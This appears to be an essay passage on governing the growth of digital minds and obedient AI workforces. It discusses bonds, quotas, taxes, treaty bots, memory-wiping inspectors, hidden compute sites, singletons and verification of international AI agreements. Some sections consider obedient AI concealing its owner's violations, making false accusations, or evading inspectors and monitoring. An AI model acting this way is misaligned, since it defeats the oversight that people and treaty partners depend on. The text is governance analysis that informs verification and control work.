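A profit-seeking conglomerate and a power maximiser behave alike while growing, so it may be hard to tell which one a rival is. Offering the rival a well-enforced agreement is a partial test, because a profit-seeking conglomerate has reason to accept it. But it might still refuse because it distrusts the inspectors.

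### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. They expect that societies would soon restrict its use, because a few people would otherwise have huge numbers of children they couldn't support and bankrupt the welfare system. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds. They suggest that would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or obtain a permit from a limited quota.

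A bond prevents destitution but does little to slow population growth while copying is profitable. If a digital worker costs $1,000 a year to run and savings earn 5%, a $20,000 bond supports it indefinitely, even if its owner goes bankrupt or its skills become obsolete. In the earlier example, however, the first extra copies each produce $60,000 a year, so each one earns the price of its bond in about four months.

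Even the last copy worth making earns enough to justify its bond. It earns only $1,000 a year, but the interest on the bond pays for its upkeep, so the owner keeps the full $1,000, an ordinary 5% return on the $20,000 bond. The bond therefore doesn't reduce copying, which still stops after the workforce has grown about 850,000-fold. If the bond paid no interest, each copy would cost its owner another $1,000 a year, and growth would stop at about 84,000-fold. Workers with secure funding would still compete with humans for land and energy.

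A quota on the total number of copies limits growth. Suppose governments halt the expansion at 390-fold, when each copy still produces $10,000 a year. A permit is then worth $9,000 a year, and governments that auctioned the permits would collect about 63% of total output, which could pay for a great deal of human welfare. If they gave the permits to existing owners, those owners would keep the money. Owners who want more copies could also buy permits from others, so the quota would not stop a few owners from controlling most of the digital population.

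An owner who hides a copy gains the same $9,000 each year. Hanson told io9 something similar about minimum wages for ems. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies, and stopping them might take draconian enforcement. A quota on computing power would be harder to get around than a quota on the number of workers, which would encourage owners to run fewer and faster ones, since a worker that runs at a thousand times human speed can do the work of a thousand.

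Shulman and Bostrom's rule that copies share one vote would protect elections. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that the law might give copies from illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin, to remove the incentive to make them. Both rules need a reliable record of who copied whom, and neither restrains an owner who wants copies only for their labour.

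### Taxes that remove the reward for growing fastest

A tax could stop expanders from pulling ahead while leaving owners free to expand, but a flat income tax would not do this. Suppose a conglomerate and a pension fund each earn 100. The conglomerate reinvests everything, while the fund spends 20 on its members and reinvests 80. After a flat 20% tax, the conglomerate would reinvest 80 and the fund, if it still spent a fifth of what remained, would reinvest 64. The conglomerate would still be reinvesting 25% more than the fund.

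If owners can subtract what they spend on people from their tax bill, the fund owes 20, has already spent 20 on its members, and pays nothing. The conglomerate pays 20. Both reinvest 80, so they grow at the same rate and keep their shares, and the government can spend the conglomerate's 20 on people who own nothing. Trammell and Patel, who forecast extreme inequality, also make an exception for heavy taxes on capital.

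This tax stops selection among owners but not the growth of the digital workforce, because both owners still reinvest most of their income. It protects humans by keeping their share of that income at a fifth, however large the economy becomes. It requires accurately measuring every owner's income and strictly defining spending on people, because the conglomerate has a strong incentive to count investments, such as its new chip laboratory, as part of that spending. The tax fails if owners can move their workers to a country without it.

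Bostrom proposed a related policy for uploads that outsource their mental functions. He would tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents, which stay conscious and still find time for play. A complete ban would lose the productive uses of outsourcing, whereas a tax would confine it to the tasks where it brings the greatest return. He calls changing the rules that decide which types multiply fastest "modifying the fitness function". The rules don't have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because robots that feel nothing could leave them better off if the robots added more to total resources than they took.

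Bostrom expects that people who want such beings to survive would voluntarily pay too little to support them. Suppose a million owners want this, and each dollar given is worth one cent to every one of them. A dollar then does $10,000 worth of good in total, but the giver receives only one cent of that benefit. Each owner therefore leaves the giving to the others, even though all of them would gain from a compulsory fund.

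### Bans on power-maximising agents

Carlsmith's proposed limits include a ban on creating agents that value power for its own sake. Bostrom thinks preventing dangerous types from arising can only supplement other measures. Error-correcting codes could keep copies identical, but new types also appear when minds learn, gain abilities or combine their parts in new ways. Preventing all of that might require a static society with no individual experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself. He also thinks some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

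Obedience makes the AIs themselves less of a concern, since an intent-aligned AI would seek power only if its owner wanted power. But a ban on AI with dangerous values would not stop a founder who wants an empire, or a trust instructed to reinvest forever. A government could outlaw such trusts but could hardly outlaw a founder's ambition. If competition pushes every organisation some way towards valuing power, as Carlsmith expects, lawmakers would have to decide what degree of it to prohibit.

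### Countries that set no limits

A digital worker is a file, so an owner who dislikes one country's rules can run it in another. Hanson told io9 that if most places were slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy would thrive in the few that adopted them quickly, and those places "would soon dominate the world". He expects the rules that last to be those that give a country an advantage, such as intellectual property laws that encourage innovation.

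The share formula gives a rough idea of what "soon" might mean. Suppose a permissive country starts with 1% of world output and doubles its economy every 18 months, as in Hanson's formal model, while the rest of the world bans copying and grows at 3% a year. The permissive country would produce half of all output after about 11 years. If its economy doubled every month, which Hanson considers possible, it would reach half in less than seven months. But if it doubled every 18 months and the rest of the world adopted limits that made its own growth rate only a fifth lower than the permissive country's, reaching half would take about 50 years. Mild limits therefore leave much more time to persuade the holdout than a ban does.

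Shulman suggests that as the cautious countries fell behind, they might abandon their regulations, or keep them while the permissive country used its growing power to spread its values, perhaps by force. He also thinks superorganisms would be harder to deter from war because they could replace their dead with new copies. A superorganism might therefore launch a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy even if retaliation would kill 90% of its own members, a loss ordinary people would see as a catastrophe. This worry is smaller when the workers are obedient AI, because the human owners who give the orders cannot replace themselves, though owners with very good shelters might still take the risk.

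However, a permissive country can grow its digital population only if it can get hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few companies control the supply of AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. If the countries that host these companies agreed on a limit, they could refuse to supply any country that rejected it. That country would then have to build its own chip industry before it could multiply its digital workers.

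This advantage may not last. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that the period of such concentrated chip-making is ending. Resources in space could weaken the cautious countries further. Bostrom and Shulman note that the vast majority of future resources lie beyond Earth, even counting only those in the solar system, so a society that reached them first could far outgrow the others. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources.

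### Inspectors that report and forget

If rival countries agree on a limit, they will need inspectors, and each country will fear that the other's inspectors are spies. Shulman suggests a way around this for two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism. Teams of copies from both sides would carry out the inspections. They would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all of them could examine the same sensor feeds. Each member would have its own way to warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to contain a code. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, erasing any secrets they had seen. More states could join until the teams covered the whole world.

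Bostrom and Shulman describe a simpler version for privately owned computers. A digital inspector gets full access, reports whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. An inspector limited to one yes-or-no answer a day could reveal at most 365 bits of information a year, so it could not smuggle out a one-terabyte model file, which contains eight trillion bits. But even a single bit could be valuable if an enemy could learn from it whether a submarine was in port.

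Joint inspection teams would suit obedient AI because neither side has to trust the other's inspectors. Each inspector looks for the other side's violations because its own principal wants to know about them. It might conceal its own side's violations, so the other side's inspectors must be able to find them without its help. It might also make a false accusation if its principal wanted one, so both sides need access to the same evidence.

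### Whether obedient AI makes promises easier to keep

Obedient AI workers make it easier for an owner to keep an agreement to limit copying, but they don't make the agreement harder to break. If an owner agreed to stop at a million workers and then changed its mind, those workers would obey an order to conceal another million.

Human employees are more likely than obedient digital workers to expose a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Whistleblower programmes are among the easiest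 to set up because they need no new technology, but their success depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. A secret data centre run by obedient digital workers would have very few human accomplices, and the digital workers would never report it. The methods that are easiest to use now would therefore lose much of their value as digital workers replaced people.

Owners could make their promises more credible by giving up some of their AI's obedience. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement whatever its signatories later want. Because such a system could exercise judgement, it could enforce terms too vague for an ordinary contract. Two rivals might build one together and make it transparent enough for both to understand, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could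 design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build anything capable enough.

Neither method is dependable yet. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute found no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a country cannot verify its own AI's goals, it will struggle to verify those of a treaty bot that its rival helped to build.

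Bostrom and Shulman also think AI will help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. In the game between two ordinary owners, both prefer 3 each to 2 each, but one might hold out for a split of 3.5 to 2.5 and threaten to race unless it gets one. Better forecasts could keep both sides from overestimating their own strength, and credible commitments might discourage some threats. The same technology could also help companies form cartels against governments that want to regulate them.

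### One authority for the whole world

Bostrom concludes that if free competition leads to a terrible outcome, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can produce less than it might without being outcompeted, unlike a single country that favours play and art over output.

A singleton could be a world government, but Bostrom's examples also include a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, and a moral code that everyone shares and that secures its own enforcement. A singleton could interfere very little in daily life, and it could allow experiments because it would still be able to step in if one turned out to be dangerous. It would also have to prevent rivals from developing within it, perhaps by taxing eudaemonic agents and other types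 differently.

Bostrom considers whether a singleton might emerge without a plan. If powerful agents fought over resources, they would probably form shifting alliances, with eudaemonic agents on several sides. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Competing alliances would then bid for members, and some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the eventual winner. The winning alliance would be a singleton, but only after a war. Bostrom would rather build one directly. He thinks better surveillance and lie detection might help, and that a series of disasters could speed up the political process.

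Bostrom would govern distant settlers by building into each one a desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on. He would also require stricter checks as technology improved. If the chance of any defection were 1% in the first generation and halved with each generation after that, the total chance would never exceed 2%.

### Tyranny, stagnation and error

The tools that could enforce a fair agreement would work equally well for a dictator. Shulman imagines police copied from one loyal mind, numerous enough to assign an officer to every resident, and reset so often that none has time to change its views. They could uphold a liberal constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom also accepts that a singleton might increase the risk of a global regime that oppresses people forever. Foreign armies have often ended tyrannies, but a singleton would face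 no foreign armies, and its obedient soldiers would never mutiny. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several parties to share control of any autonomous police or army from the start.

Carlsmith fears that even a well-meaning authority would behave like a guild or a monopoly, keeping newcomers out and growing incompetent. It could also make the same mistake everywhere. If a world authority banned most digital workers in the belief that they suffer, when they would in fact have had good lives, no country without the ban would be left to show that it was wrong. Carlsmith observes that people like top-down control when they imagine their favourite version of it, but then get a different one. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least where power maximisers are concerned.

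Hanson rejects that conclusion. He argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that rot or destroy themselves. Other companies replace a failing company and other states replace a failing state, but a failing world government would have no rival to replace it. He also suspects that central rulers would stop civilisation from spreading to places they would find hard to control. He thinks competition has, on average, produced lives worth living throughout the half-billion-year history of brains, so he doesn't expect it to destroy everything of value now. He is content for his descendants' values to change as the world changes. He might risk a single global power if he were quite sure that every alternative led to a future of almost no value, but he is nowhere near that sure.

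He opposes strict limits on digital reproduction for a related reason. He thinks the world's dominant culture is drifting into unsustainable habits, such as very low birth rates, because cultures no longer compete hard enough to weed them out. He predicts that falling population will bring a long pause in innovation, and that small groups with large families, such as the Amish, may eventually take over. In his view, rapid copying of digital minds would bring back strong selection between cultures, and tight control over those minds would prevent it. He also thinks such control looks a lot like slavery. To fix bad institutions, he proposes testing new ones on a small scale and letting others adopt those that succeed.

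The charge of slavery is serious for brain emulations, because they start out with human wishes, but less serious for an AI with no interests of its own. Hanson's hope for cultural renewal also depends on digital minds being free to choose how they live. Obedient workers lack that freedom, so competition would select among their owners' investment policies and might not renew culture at all. His warning about rot is harder to answer, because it applies to any institution powerful enough to enforce a worldwide quota.

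The worse competition would be, the more risk of tyranny is worth taking to avoid it. Suppose a good global authority would preserve 90% of the value the future could have, and a tyranny none of it. If unlimited competition would preserve 40%, the authority is the better choice as long as the chance of tyranny is below about 56%. If competition would preserve 80%, the chance must be below 11%. Hanson evidently thinks competition would preserve something like the higher share. Bostrom does not claim to know, and his case for a singleton depends on the default course being terrible. A treaty that limited only computing power would be less risky, since countries could still compete and learn from one another in every other way.

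### How far governments have got

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the reach of bad actors.

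None of the four limits copying, reinvestment or the size of an owner's workforce. If the first succeeded completely, every AI would be under human control, which is the starting assumption of the argument from rivalry.

Britain hopes to conclude the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Britain will seek common international standards before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20's existing statement, *AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026), has a different emphasis and opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Governments that value AI chiefly for growth are unlikely to begin by limiting it.

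Research on verification has gone further, though much of it is still theoretical. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A meter built into each chip to count its operations might take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the data entering and leaving a computing cluster, so that rival parties could check that data later. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

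Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden computing sites the weakest point in such agreements. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive outward features. Investigators have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. A deliberately concealed site might escape detection even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

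That is alarming if one hidden site could cause a catastrophe, the danger these agreements address, but it matters much less for limiting digital populations. If one H100 can match one human brain, as in Carlsmith's rough estimate, a million missing chips might run a million digital workers, compared with billions of human workers. If all new chips went to monitored sites, the hidden workforce could grow only through better software, and an owner who stayed small enough to escape notice could not take most of the world's resources.

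The larger problem is that most proposals limit training rather than copying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on locating hardware and checking that nobody is using it for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and the four that set numerical limits all cap the computation used to train a model. Copying a finished worker requires no further training, so an owner could obey such a cap and still run a billion copies. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. If those caps applied to each site, they would allow roughly 10,000 or 100,000 brain-sized workers per site, and an owner could build more sites. Only two of the eight proposals cap chip production, which would limit the whole digital workforce until better software allowed each chip to run more workers.
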